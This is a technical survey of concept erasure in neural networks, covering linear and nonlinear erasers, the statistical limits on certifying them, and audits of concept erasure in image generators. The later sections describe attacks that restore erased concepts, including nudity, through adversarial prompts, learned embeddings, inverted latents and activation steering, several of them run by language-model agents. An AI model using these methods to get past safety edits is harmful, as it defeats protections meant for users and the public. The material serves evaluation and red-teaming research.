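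dw/dt = ca and da/dt = −cw, with c = 1/(1 + e^(wa)).

These equations move the point (w, a) around a circle forever. If the circle is small, the adversary is right about half the time. But if the encoder is frozen at any moment when a is not zero, a new classifier trained on its output will reach 100 per cent accuracy.

Similar cycling can occur in real encoders, although they have many more coordinates and a task to perform. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that it can arise whatever the adversary's capacity. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that the encoder and adversary got stuck in local minima where the adversary predicted the attribute poorly, but an adversary trained afterwards predicted it easily.

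An encoder can make a particular classifier fail either by losing the information or by keeping it in a form that the classifier, with its current weights, misreads. Gradient reversal rewards both equally, and the adversary's score does not show which happened. The same score would be better evidence of erasure if the encoder had been trained without reference to that classifier, because training would not have favoured encodings that happen to defeat it.

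Even a new classifier can miss an attribute simply because the representations have not been rescaled. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) re-examined two adversarial methods whose inventors had reported near-perfect removal of a sensitive attribute from census data. A new classifier with the adversary's architecture could not predict the attribute from the finished representations until each coordinate was rescaled to the same average and spread. Building a similar rescaling step into the adversary during training made little difference.

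### Word embeddings scored by the definition they minimise

Attempts to remove gender bias from word embeddings had a similar fault. Word embeddings assign each word a vector, and in 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their debiasing method set the projection of neutral words on a gender direction to zero. A 2018 method retrained the embeddings to put most of the gender information in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods minimised the proposed measure, so they inevitably scored very well on it.

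Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for the bias instead in the distances between supposedly neutral words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words with the 2016 method and 85.6 per cent with the 2018 one, down from 99.9 and 100 per cent before debiasing.

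Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender association of 88.9 per cent of them after the 2016 method and 96.5 per cent after the 2018 one, compared with 98.3 and 98.7 per cent without debiasing. They conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it, so reducing the measurement doesn't remove the association.

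### Projecting until the classifier fails

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single predetermined direction with directions found by training. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors for which its score is zero. That classifier can no longer predict the concept, but another may, so INLP trains a new one on the projected activations and repeats the process until no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class. With two classes, each round removes one dimension. For biographies encoded by BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers.

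This stopping rule is a self-report, but a better one than an adversary's score, because each classifier starts from scratch and trains on fixed activations. However, it belongs to the same family, and uses the same data and training procedure, as the classifiers that chose every previous projection. The loop would also end if training went badly. The check from the theory of LEACE, whether PΣ = 0, has neither weakness, and a user can apply it to INLP's final projection.

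After 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network trained on the resulting vectors still reached 85.0 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had aimed to defeat only linear classifiers. A different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored no better than chance on the same vectors, so someone who had tried only that one would have reported that the gender information was gone.

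Many of INLP's rounds may also be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the two class means. This single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' other relationships less. It also satisfies PΣ = 0 on the data used to compute the means.

### Why a probe's direction is not the concept's direction

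INLP and adversarial removal use a classifier as a stand-in for the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the stand-in can be wrong even in conditions that favour it.

The lemma assumes a fixed encoder whose output divides cleanly into concept features and task features. The concept features alone allow a linear classifier to predict the concept perfectly, so task features cannot improve its accuracy. Training maximizes the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, and ordinary logistic training approaches the same solution on such data if it runs long enough. The lemma also assumes that the task features predict the concept among the examples nearest the boundary of the ideal, concept-only classifier. The trained classifier will then give the task features some weight, because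 tilting the boundary slightly towards them moves it away from the nearest examples, and the other examples are too far away for a slight tilt to reduce the margin.

Suppose each biography has two coordinates, profession and gender. The women are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), the men at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). Profession doesn't predict gender here, since each gender has one person with profession 1 and one with −1. A probe that uses only the gender coordinate is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates gives the women 2 and the men −2, so it is also always right, but its margin is larger, 2/√2 or about 1.41, so training produces this probe.

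INLP then removes the direction of the sum, which moves the women to (0, 0) and (−2, 2) and the men to (0, 0) and (2, −2). The two points at (0, 0) no longer encode profession, and the other two still differ in gender. A second round removes that difference and sends all four points to (0, 0). Projecting out the difference between the class means would have deleted only the gender coordinate and left every profession intact.

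Kumar and colleagues prove that both errors occur more generally. The first projection can mix concept and task features so that later rounds cannot separate them, and enough rounds can destroy everything. For adversarial removal, they show that an encoder that keeps some of the concept can leave the adversary exactly as accurate as one that removes it, while separating the task's classes by a wider margin. Training can therefore select the encoder that keeps some of the concept.

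Their experiments dropped these assumptions. As a sanity check, they applied INLP to classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so a correct removal should have changed nothing. In one test, the task was to recognize contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradictions and negation words were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the task classifier to guessing. The fall in accuracy was therefore not proof that the classifier had relied on negation.

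Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where task and concept labels agreed 80 per cent of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probabilities by about 25 points, more than before INLP began. Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and on two sets of tweets it brought no significant reduction.

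### What an independent attacker measures

These methods do remove information. In the sentiment experiment, adversarial training cut the attacker's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0. For gender, the advantage fell much less, from 10.1 to 8.5. INLP roughly halved the typical difference between women and men in how often a BERT-based classifier recognized their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095, but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Ravfogel and colleagues claimed no more than this for INLP, and wrote that "the burden of verification remains on the user."

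An independent attacker can meet part of that burden. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on how much of the concept is recoverable, since a better attacker may recover more. But that accuracy needs the right baseline. If the task is correlated with the concept, task features predict the concept even after a perfect removal, so accuracy above 50 per cent need not indicate a failure. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data rule out this explanation for their results. Kumar and colleagues object that the network may not use a recoverable attribute in its decisions. This is a fair objection to inferring discrimination from the attacker's accuracy, but it does not affect the conclusion that the attribute was still there.

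Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), then applied the attackers to other collections of text to test how far their success extended. Accuracy there was between 48.3 and 52.6 per cent, apart from 55.1 for age on blogs. Attackers trained on an encoder that had no adversarial training also mostly failed to transfer, so much of the signal was probably peculiar to the original sample. They did not retest race. Their results weaken any claim that the encoder would leak gender or age for new groups of authors, but they don't restore confidence in the adversary, because it had missed information in its own data.

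Recent erasure papers routinely train a separate probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses classifiers trained after the erasure, including nonlinear ones, and adds a statistical test of independence. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) selects its models with a linear probe, then reports two tests not used in the selection: a nonlinear probe and separate linear probes within each task class. Low overall leakage to the linear probe did not generally mean low leakage within the classes.

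Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, explicitly follow the 2018 protocol and describe their scores as measurements under a fixed procedure, not guarantees. Their eraser changes the activations in rounds, guided by a probe retrained every eight rounds. Afterwards, a new probe measures the leakage on held-out examples. But among the rounds that keep damage to a control concept acceptably low, they report the one with the lowest leakage on those same examples. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy can be as large as one percentage point, and they count any accuracy within half a point of always guessing the majority class as chance. Picking the best of many rounds can therefore make an erasure look more complete than it is. A second held-out set, used only after choosing the round, would remove this bias.

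## Erasure that must hold against every possible reader

The strongest erasure claim is that no function of the edited activations, however complicated, predicts the concept better than a constant guess. It therefore covers every attacker, including those that nobody has tried.

Let Z be an edited activation vector and C the concept's label. The claim holds exactly when Z and C are statistically independent, meaning P(C = c | Z = z) = P(C = c) for every label c and almost every vector z. If the probability of a label changed with z, a reader that output the changed probability would beat the constant guess. Independence therefore also prevents nonlinear readers and threshold rules from succeeding, which linear guardedness does not.

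### Information that is present and information that is readable

Mutual information measures how far two quantities are from being independent. Its definition starts from entropy, H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), which is the uncertainty about a label in bits. For a yes-or-no concept with evenly divided examples, the entropy is 1 bit. H(C | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of Z, and the mutual information is the difference:

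I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C | Z).

The mutual information between the representation Z and the concept C is zero if and only if they are independent. A probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on it. If a probe correctly identifies an evenly split binary concept 80 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most that of a coin weighted 80 to 20, which is about 0.72 bits. Z must then carry at least about 0.28 bits of information about C.

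By the data processing inequality, I(Z; C) cannot exceed I(X; C) if the eraser computes Z from the original activation X alone, because a reader of X can always compute Z and then do whatever a reader of Z does. If the eraser is invertible, a reader of Z can also recover X, so the two quantities are equal and the eraser has removed no information about C. Rotating the activations or adding a fixed vector, for example, leaves the mutual information unchanged. An eraser must therefore discard some information, but this doesn't reduce I(Z; C) if the discarded information isn't needed to predict C.

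An invertible edit can still look like an erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* compared ways of steering the language model Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text, including an older method that matches the averages and covariances of toxic and non-toxic activations. On activations steered with this method, new probes detected toxicity with 71.3 per cent accuracy, about what the topic of the prompt alone would allow. When the experimenters inverted the steering map, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent, close to the 86.8 per cent for untouched activations.

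If an eraser does achieve independence, the same inequality guarantees that no later layer can recover the erased information, provided the layer receives its input only through the edited activations. Language models often violate this condition because they process text one position at a time and their later layers can use information from earlier positions. The same experimenters found that this partly undid an edit at an early layer when some positions had been left unmodified.

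Mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans even if nobody without the key can read them. It proposes a measure that depends on a stated class of readers, V:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z).

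Here H_V(C | Z) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that a reader in V can achieve when predicting the label C from Z, and H_V(C) is the lowest for readers that ignore Z. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every function. If V contains only linear readers, LEACE reduces usable information to zero on the data used to fit the eraser.

The data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because processing can increase it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text makes more of its information usable. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that a network's learned representations can contain more usable information than the raw input, though never more mutual information. This is why a linear eraser at one layer doesn't prevent the erased information from becoming usable again at the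 next.

An eraser that encrypted the activations would defeat every ordinary probe but leave the mutual information between the activations and the concept intact. If the eraser used a conventional cipher, its parameters would include the key, so anyone who downloaded it could recover the concept from the activations.

### Why samples cannot confirm independence

One successful probe is enough to refute a claim of independence, as in 2018, when attacker probes recovered race from tweets. Failed probes show at most a limit on what probes of the same kind can extract, and they don't always establish that limit.

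Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, met this problem while developing a nonlinear eraser called Obliviator. Small neural networks performed at chance on the output of a simplified version, but a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each new example with selected training examples) reached about 80 per cent. After the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, they did about as well as the support vector machine. The networks were capable of detecting the concept, but had failed at first because the data were hard to train on.

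Computing LEACE's matrix product settles a claim about the dataset at hand, but independence is rarely a sensible claim to make about a dataset. If no two edited vectors are identical, a lookup table gives the correct label for every one of them. The claim has to be about the population the examples came from, and the user sees only a sample of it.

A sample is enough if the eraser has few possible outputs. Suppose it replaced every activation with one of 16 fixed vectors. A user could take 10,000 fresh examples of each class, count how often each class produces each vector, and use the counts to estimate the best accuracy any reader could achieve. The average error would be at most about two percentage points. Real erasers produce far more varied output. Even if a user recorded only the sign of each coordinate, a vector with 512 coordinates would have about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values.

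The problem already arises with a single continuous number. Suppose Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interval is divided into a trillion equal cells, and a coin toss for each cell decides whether its points belong to class A or class B. A reader with the list of tosses could then always predict the class correctly from Z. But a sample of 10,000 examples contains about 50 million pairs, and each pair shares a cell with probability one in a trillion, so the chance that any two examples share a cell is about 1 in 20,000. If none do, the labels in the sample are 10,000 separate coin tosses, just as they would be if the class were a coin toss independent of Z.

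This rules out a general certificate based on samples. Suppose a formula turned any 10,000 examples into an upper bound on the mutual information that was correct at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. For the coin-toss distributions, it would have to return at least 1 bit. Samples from an independent distribution look the same, so the formula would almost always return at least 1 bit for those too. The bound would then be useless, because a yes-or-no label never carries more than 1 bit. Assuming that labels vary smoothly with Z would exclude the coin-toss example, but the same sample can't verify that assumption. Training an eraser to defeat smooth readers can also favour violating the assumption, because scattering the labels is one way to defeat them.

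McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that compute a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and are correct with probability at least 0.99 for every possible distribution. They prove that when N is at least 50, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, whatever the true mutual information. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 23 nats, or 34 bits.

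The theorem does not hinder an attacker trying to prove that a yes-or-no concept leaks, since such a concept carries at most 1 bit, far below the limit. It matters more for claims that an eraser preserved information. If an activation vector carries hundreds of bits about its input, no such method can certify from 10,000 samples that the eraser kept more than about 34 of them.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, study tests with a yes-or-no result. For unconditional independence, a permutation test computes a measure of dependence, recomputes it after each of many random shuffles of the labels, and reports dependence if the original value is larger than almost all the shuffled ones. This controls the false positive rate for every distribution, and the test can detect many kinds of dependence. But no test can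 reliably detect all of them, so a negative result doesn't establish independence.

Their own theorem concerns conditional independence, which means that Z reveals nothing about C to a reader who already knows a third variable. Suppose this variable is continuous, such as a score for the severity of a disease, and a test raises false alarms at most 5 per cent of the time under every conditionally independent distribution. By the theorem, the test also raises an alarm at most 5 per cent of the time under every other distribution, however large the sample. Ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random one time in twenty would work as well. A valid and useful test therefore needs assumptions about the data.

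The theorem does not apply to a third variable with only a few values, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. In that case a user can test each group separately and combine the results.

### Obliviator and the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion

Obliviator trains an encoder to reduce the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). LEACE removes the covariance between the label and each coordinate, and HSIC extends covariance to a very large family of smooth functions of the coordinates. A kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors, determines the family. HSIC sums the squared strengths of all the separate ways in which functions of Z and functions of C vary together. For kernels called characteristic, the HSIC of the whole population is zero if and only if Z and C are independent.

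In each round, the encoder first learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the HSIC high between its output and the original activations, as well as any available task labels. Then an algebraic step picks functions of the output that have zero covariance with the concept on the data but covary strongly with what the user wants to keep. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

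The theoretical guarantee requires the population HSIC to be exactly zero, but training only makes an estimate of it small, and a small value doesn't guarantee that little information remains. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that multiplying Z by a small enough number brings HSIC arbitrarily close to zero, even though this scaling is invertible and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Obliviator rescales its output to prevent this particular shortcut.

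For speed, it also replaces the full kernel with between 1,500 and 6,000 random features, so even an exact zero would show only that the classes have the same average on each of those features. Akbari and colleagues state their remaining assumption, that any dependence has a smooth structure, and describe a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

The evidence is therefore experimental. The attacker was fairly strong, consisting of three neural networks and seven support vector machines trained on each erased representation, with the highest accuracy of the ten reported. On three standard datasets with representations from a fine-tuned BERT, this accuracy fell to about what always guessing the largest class would achieve, while the best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 points above that level.

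How much erasing a concept lowers accuracy on a task depends on how closely the two are related. In one experiment, Obliviator erased dialect, as a stand-in for race, from representations of tweets until attackers could predict it with only 55 per cent accuracy. When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80 per cent of sad ones were in Standard American English, it fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

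Any eraser causes some loss on data with such a skew. Suppose the two dialects have equally many tweets, of which 80 per cent are happy in one and 20 per cent in the other. If Z is independent of dialect, a sentiment classifier that reads Z must predict "happy" equally often for both. Its error rates for the two dialects then add up to at least 60 percentage points, so on average it is wrong on at least 30 per cent of all tweets.

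### MANCE and edits that stay near real activations

No theorem guarantees that MANCE, the iterative eraser by Avitan and colleagues, achieves complete erasure, even under ideal conditions. Its central assumption is that activations from natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that edits along this surface should do less damage to other information than edits that leave it.

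In each round, MANCE uses a nonlinear probe to find the direction in which a small change to an activation would most affect the prediction of the concept. It then finds the activation's nearest neighbours among the unedited activations, computes the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these. Each step moves the activation by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then deletes two directions in which the covariances of the two classes differ most.

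Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE++ on 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender and safety. They allowed it to reduce accuracy on a control task, such as predicting professions, by at most three points. MANCE++ met this limit in 37 combinations, and in those a new attacker was on average only as accurate as always guessing the most common class. After LEACE alone, the attacker's accuracy was 18.6 points above that baseline. A version of MANCE++ without the restriction to the surface met the limit in only 30 combinations and left 9.8 points of leakage, which supports the hypothesis about preservation. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ succeeded in 33 combinations and left 1.6 points of leakage.

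The standard attacker in these tests was a network with 128 hidden units, trained for 200 steps, but the probe that guided the erasure had 512 units and was trained for 800 steps. A stricter test would include support vector machines, because they detected information that networks had missed in the simplified Obliviator.

LEACE's certificate no longer applies to the final output of MANCE++, because the later steps move each activation differently and can separate the class averages again. A user who wants linear guardedness can recompute these averages at the end to check whether they are equal.

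### An autoencoder that leaves out the concept

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* comes closest to guaranteeing complete nonlinear erasure. Its encoder turns an activation X into a code Z of 512 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs X from Z and the label C. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between Z and C. If reconstruction succeeds, Z must contain everything in X that the label doesn't supply.

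The theorem assumes that each activation is a function of the concept and of a second factor U, which contains everything else and is independent of the concept. It also assumes that different pairs of U and C always produce different activations, and the proof treats all quantities as discrete. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U),

which is the most information about X that any code independent of C can keep, provided the encoder computes the code from X without added randomness. The proof is short. Because Z is a function of X and independent of C, I(X; Z) equals H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero.

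This theorem assumes that Z is independent of C and derives that such a code preserves as much as possible, so it can't be used to check that the concept is gone. The assumption about U is also doubtful for biographies, where profession and gender are correlated, and the paper calls it idealized. In a simulation that gradually strengthened the link between U and C, attackers stayed at chance and the code lost only the part of U that was tied to the concept.

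A user can measure a trained model's reconstruction error, but turning this into a bound on lost information requires knowing how sensitively U depends on X, and U is unobservable. The user can also test the independence premise on held-out data. The experimenters did this for two collections of tweets with a permutation test on 20 separate samples of each size.

| Samples in which the test rejected independence | 1,000 tweets each | 2,000 tweets each | 5,000 tweets each |
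|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of other users | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the trained codes were independent of dialect, a test at the 5 per cent level would reject independence about once in 20 runs. Ten or more rejections in 20 runs would occur about once in 90 million attempts, so these codes are not independent of dialect and the theorem's premise is false for them. Stopping at 1,000 tweets per sample would have missed this dependence. The remaining dependence is weak compared with that in the original BERT activations, which failed the test every time at all three sample sizes.

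Attackers also found some leakage. On tweets labelled for mentions of other users, always guessing the same dialect gives 50.1 per cent accuracy. A neural network reached 52.9 per cent, a support vector machine 56.0, and a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training examples 57.3. For gender in biographies, always guessing the same gender gives 53.7 per cent, and the same three types of attacker reached between 54.3 and 56.8.

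The next table shows how much useful information the erasure removed in biographies. It compares the two erasers at about the same gender accuracy. Obliviator's lower figures generally come from training without profession labels, which the autoencoder never uses.

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure (%) | Profession accuracy, unedited (%) | Autoencoder (%) | Obliviator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
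| BERT | 56 | 80.5 | 74 | 56–61 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57 | 84.8 | 76 | 50–70 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63 | 83.4 | 81 | 66–74 |

LLaMA kept the most accuracy but also leaked the most. The autoencoder's figures come from the best of five training runs, chosen by the trade-off between leakage and accuracy, so a typical run may do somewhat worse.

A classifier can work directly with the erased code, but a language model needs an activation in its original format. When the experimenters decoded the 512-number code and inserted the result into Qwen2.5-7B, the model no longer wrote usable text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. For most of their steering experiments, they therefore kept the original activation and added the difference between two decoded versions, one for each label. This restored fluent text, but the new activation depends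 on the original as well as the erased code, so even if the code were perfectly independent of toxicity, the data processing inequality would not extend that independence to the activation the model uses.

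## Concepts erased from image generators and the tests that find them again

When someone erases a concept from an image generator, success depends on the pictures the generator then produces. It should no longer draw golf balls, for instance, or imitate Van Gogh, but should draw everything else as before.

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. A text encoder first converts the prompt into vectors, roughly one per word. The model then starts from a grid of random numbers. At each step t, a network called the denoiser reads the prompt's vectors and estimates the noise ε in the current grid xₜ. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, describe a common deterministic version, whose steps amount to

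x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) ε) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ x̂ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) ε.

The first line subtracts the estimated noise to guess the finished picture, and the second mixes slightly less noise back in. The number aₜ rises towards 1 as the picture emerges. The prompt influences ε through cross-attention layers, which use weight matrices to pass information from the prompt's vectors to each region of the picture. In this version, the same weights, prompt and starting noise always give the same picture, so anyone can reproduce a failure.

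Researchers disagree about how much an erasure should achieve. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires a low probability of unwanted pictures on a chosen set of prompts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires that the finished model never produce the concept, however it is used, which is far harder to establish.

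### Training the concept away or solving for new weights

One family of erasers fine-tunes the denoiser. In Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the original model estimates the noise twice, once with the concept c as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The model being edited then learns to answer c with

ε(empty) − γ[ε(c) − ε(empty)].

The bracketed term is the direction the concept pulls the picture, so the model learns to go the opposite way, with a strength set by γ. A low training loss is evidence only about the prompts used in training. Li, Xiong and colleagues warn in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) that related prompts in different words can bring the concept back.

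The other family computes new weights from a formula, usually for the matrices that read the prompt. Let W₀ be such a matrix, c the vector for "golf ball" and c* the vector for a harmless replacement, "sphere". Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for the matrix W that minimises

‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ‖Wp − W₀p‖²,

where the sum runs over the vectors p of concepts to preserve. The solution takes seconds, but it is a compromise whenever the terms conflict.

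Zhang and colleagues avoid the compromise by restricting the edit to directions that no preserved vector uses. If u is the part of c perpendicular to all the preserved vectors, and u isn't zero, their method gives

W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)uᵀ/(u·u).

The new matrix satisfies Wc = W₀c* exactly because u·c = u·u, and it satisfies Wp = W₀p for every preserved vector p because u·p = 0. A checker can confirm both equations with a few matrix products.

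### A solved equation and the pictures that follow

LEACE's equation, PΣ = 0, provably prevents every linear classifier from recovering the erased concept, but no such theorem shows that satisfying Wc = W₀c* stops the model from drawing golf balls. For any other vector v, the effect of the edit depends only on u·v. If another phrase for golf balls has u·v close to zero, W's output for that phrase hardly changes, and the rest of the denoiser can still draw them.

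The equation has an exact solution in each of the following experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but their results varied. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that many erasure studies use, their method cut the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the target from 85.9 to 0.8 per cent across ten kinds of object. The share fell only from 81.5 to 26 per cent for Picasso's style, and from 99 to 12 per cent for churches on FLUX, a newer generator.

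An edit can also solve the equation for the wrong vector. UCE's published code used only the last word of a phrase, so it replaced "ball" and left "golf" unchanged. The classifier still found golf balls in 56 per cent of the pictures. "Cassette player" had the same problem. For one of the two phrases, editing every word reduced the share of pictures still showing the object from 12 to 2 per cent.

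Even the preservation theorem holds only for the vectors in the equation. On Stable Diffusion, the double-projection edit lowered accuracy on the other nine objects by 2.4 points on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text encoder adds each word's position to its vector and mixes in information from neighbouring words, so the vector that reaches W in a real prompt isn't exactly p. On FLUX, they edited the word vectors before either step, and accuracy dropped by 0.6 points.

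### An audit of 78 erasures

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tested whether edited models still drew the erased concept on request. They then tested whether the models that didn't could be made to draw it. They paired each of 13 concepts (four objects, four painters' styles, four characters or logos, and nudity) with each of six erasers. They ran 200 trials for each of the 78 pairs, using 20 prompts with ten starting noises each. Every prompt had a twin that changed only the concept, for example from a cat to a dog in the same street.

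The original model provided two controls. It drew the concept in 92 per cent of trials on average, and the detector wrongly reported the concept in 9 per cent of the twins' pictures. In about 3,200 of the 15,600 trials (21 per cent), the original model passed both controls and the edited model still drew the concept from the plain prompt.

The detector score needed to count a picture as one of these failures was sometimes very low. In a pilot test with cats, a score of about 0.003 was enough, while the later recovery tests required 0.25, so some of the 3,200 pictures may contain only a trace of the concept. Failure rates also varied. UCE failed in 5 of 200 trials with cats, and an eraser called SPEED failed in 146 of 200 with bicycles. Eleven pairs had too few clean trials to continue, seven of them with SPEED.

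For the other 67 pairs, Shi and colleagues tried to restore the concept from inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained these only on the original model's activations, so the edit could not affect the dictionary. At each of three layers, they then chose ten features that responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the edit. They added the original model's response on these features to the edited model's activations while it processed a prompt naming the concept. They added the same direction for every test prompt, and the test scenes were new.

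A pair counted as recovered if this produced the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than adding the same amounts to random features, and a paired statistical test also favoured it. Of the 67 pairs, 22 were recovered with one rule for choosing the layers and 37 with another. Forty were recovered with at least one rule. These were 26 of the 28 pairs with objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 with styles, characters or logos.

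Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they had seen some test results before settling parts of the method. In a new test of UCE's cat erasure, with the whole method fixed in advance, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures, and in none of those made with random features. The gain of 14.6 percentage points fell short of the 20-point standard, though the detector found cats in only 21 of 48 pictures even from the original model. In a pilot test of the double-projection method on FLUX, it found English springers in 11 of 48 pictures, compared with 8 of 48 for random features, a difference that chance could easily produce.

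The detectors sometimes gave high scores to fragments, such as cat fur with no cat. Seurat's style seemed to return in 94 per cent of pictures from one ESD model, but this fell to 19 per cent when Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the classifier's labels. The original model's score fell only from 88 to 75 per cent. Human judges were more favourable about cats, finding a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

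### Agents that invent tests, and inputs other than words

A fixed list of prompts covers few of the ways people use an image generator. Xue and colleagues built STACE, a system of language-model agents that designs new tests in rounds. One agent uses summaries of published research to propose a way to expose the erased concept. A second criticises the proposal for being unoriginal, impractical or vague, and the first revises it. Another agent writes and runs the code, a detector or a vision-language model judges the pictures, and a summary goes into the next round.

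Xue and colleagues compared STACE with five other methods based on language models, using four categories of concept. STACE found 4.3 per cent more failures than the best of the five. They also tested it on two image generators, six erasers and three strengths of erasure.

A proposed test succeeds if at least one of its k attempts produces a picture that the judge marks as containing the concept. More attempts therefore make a false alarm more likely. If the judge wrongly marked 2 per cent of clean pictures, ten independent attempts would produce a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time.

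Weng and colleagues' benchmark tests ordinary text prompts, learned embeddings, which are vectors fitted to example pictures and inserted among the prompt's vectors, and inverted latents, which are starting grids computed by running the diffusion process backwards from a picture. For embeddings and latents, the attacker either has the edited model's weights or must work from the original model, so there are five settings in total. They tested ten everyday object classes with 150 prompts each and used an object detector to measure how often the concept appeared.

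| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Plain prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 |

Receler, a fine-tuning method, probably resisted attack because it trains against adversarial prompts. When attackers had the weights and used inputs other than text, models erased without such training generated the erased concept in more than 90 per cent of pictures.

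### When a failed attack is evidence

A failed attack supports an erasure claim only if the attack had a fair chance of succeeding. The attacker should therefore be independent of the eraser, unlike the adversary in gradient reversal. Receler's result meets this condition because Weng and colleagues took their adversarial prompts from a separate method, although the result covers only text.

The attack also needs a positive control, a run on the original model to show that the prompts and the detector can find the concept when it is there. In the tests by Weng and colleagues, the original model scored 95 per cent on adversarial prompts, which provides this control. The control was much weaker for Monet in the sparse-autoencoder audit, where the strict detector found the style in only 47 per cent of the original model's test pictures, so a failure to recover Monet is weaker evidence that the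 style has gone.

Results mean little unless we know the attacker's budget and access. Shi and colleagues compared several attacks on the same 67 pairs. The comparison here uses the first of their two rules for choosing layers.

| Attack | What it uses | Average success (%) | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sampling noise | One picture | 4 | 1 |
| Different sampling noise | Best of 24 pictures | 39 | 38 |
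| Selected features | Activations of both models, one picture | 21 | 22 |
| Optimised prompt | A target picture and about 400 optimisation steps | 42 | 42 |
| Learned embedding | 25 example pictures and 5,000 training steps | 66 | 56 |

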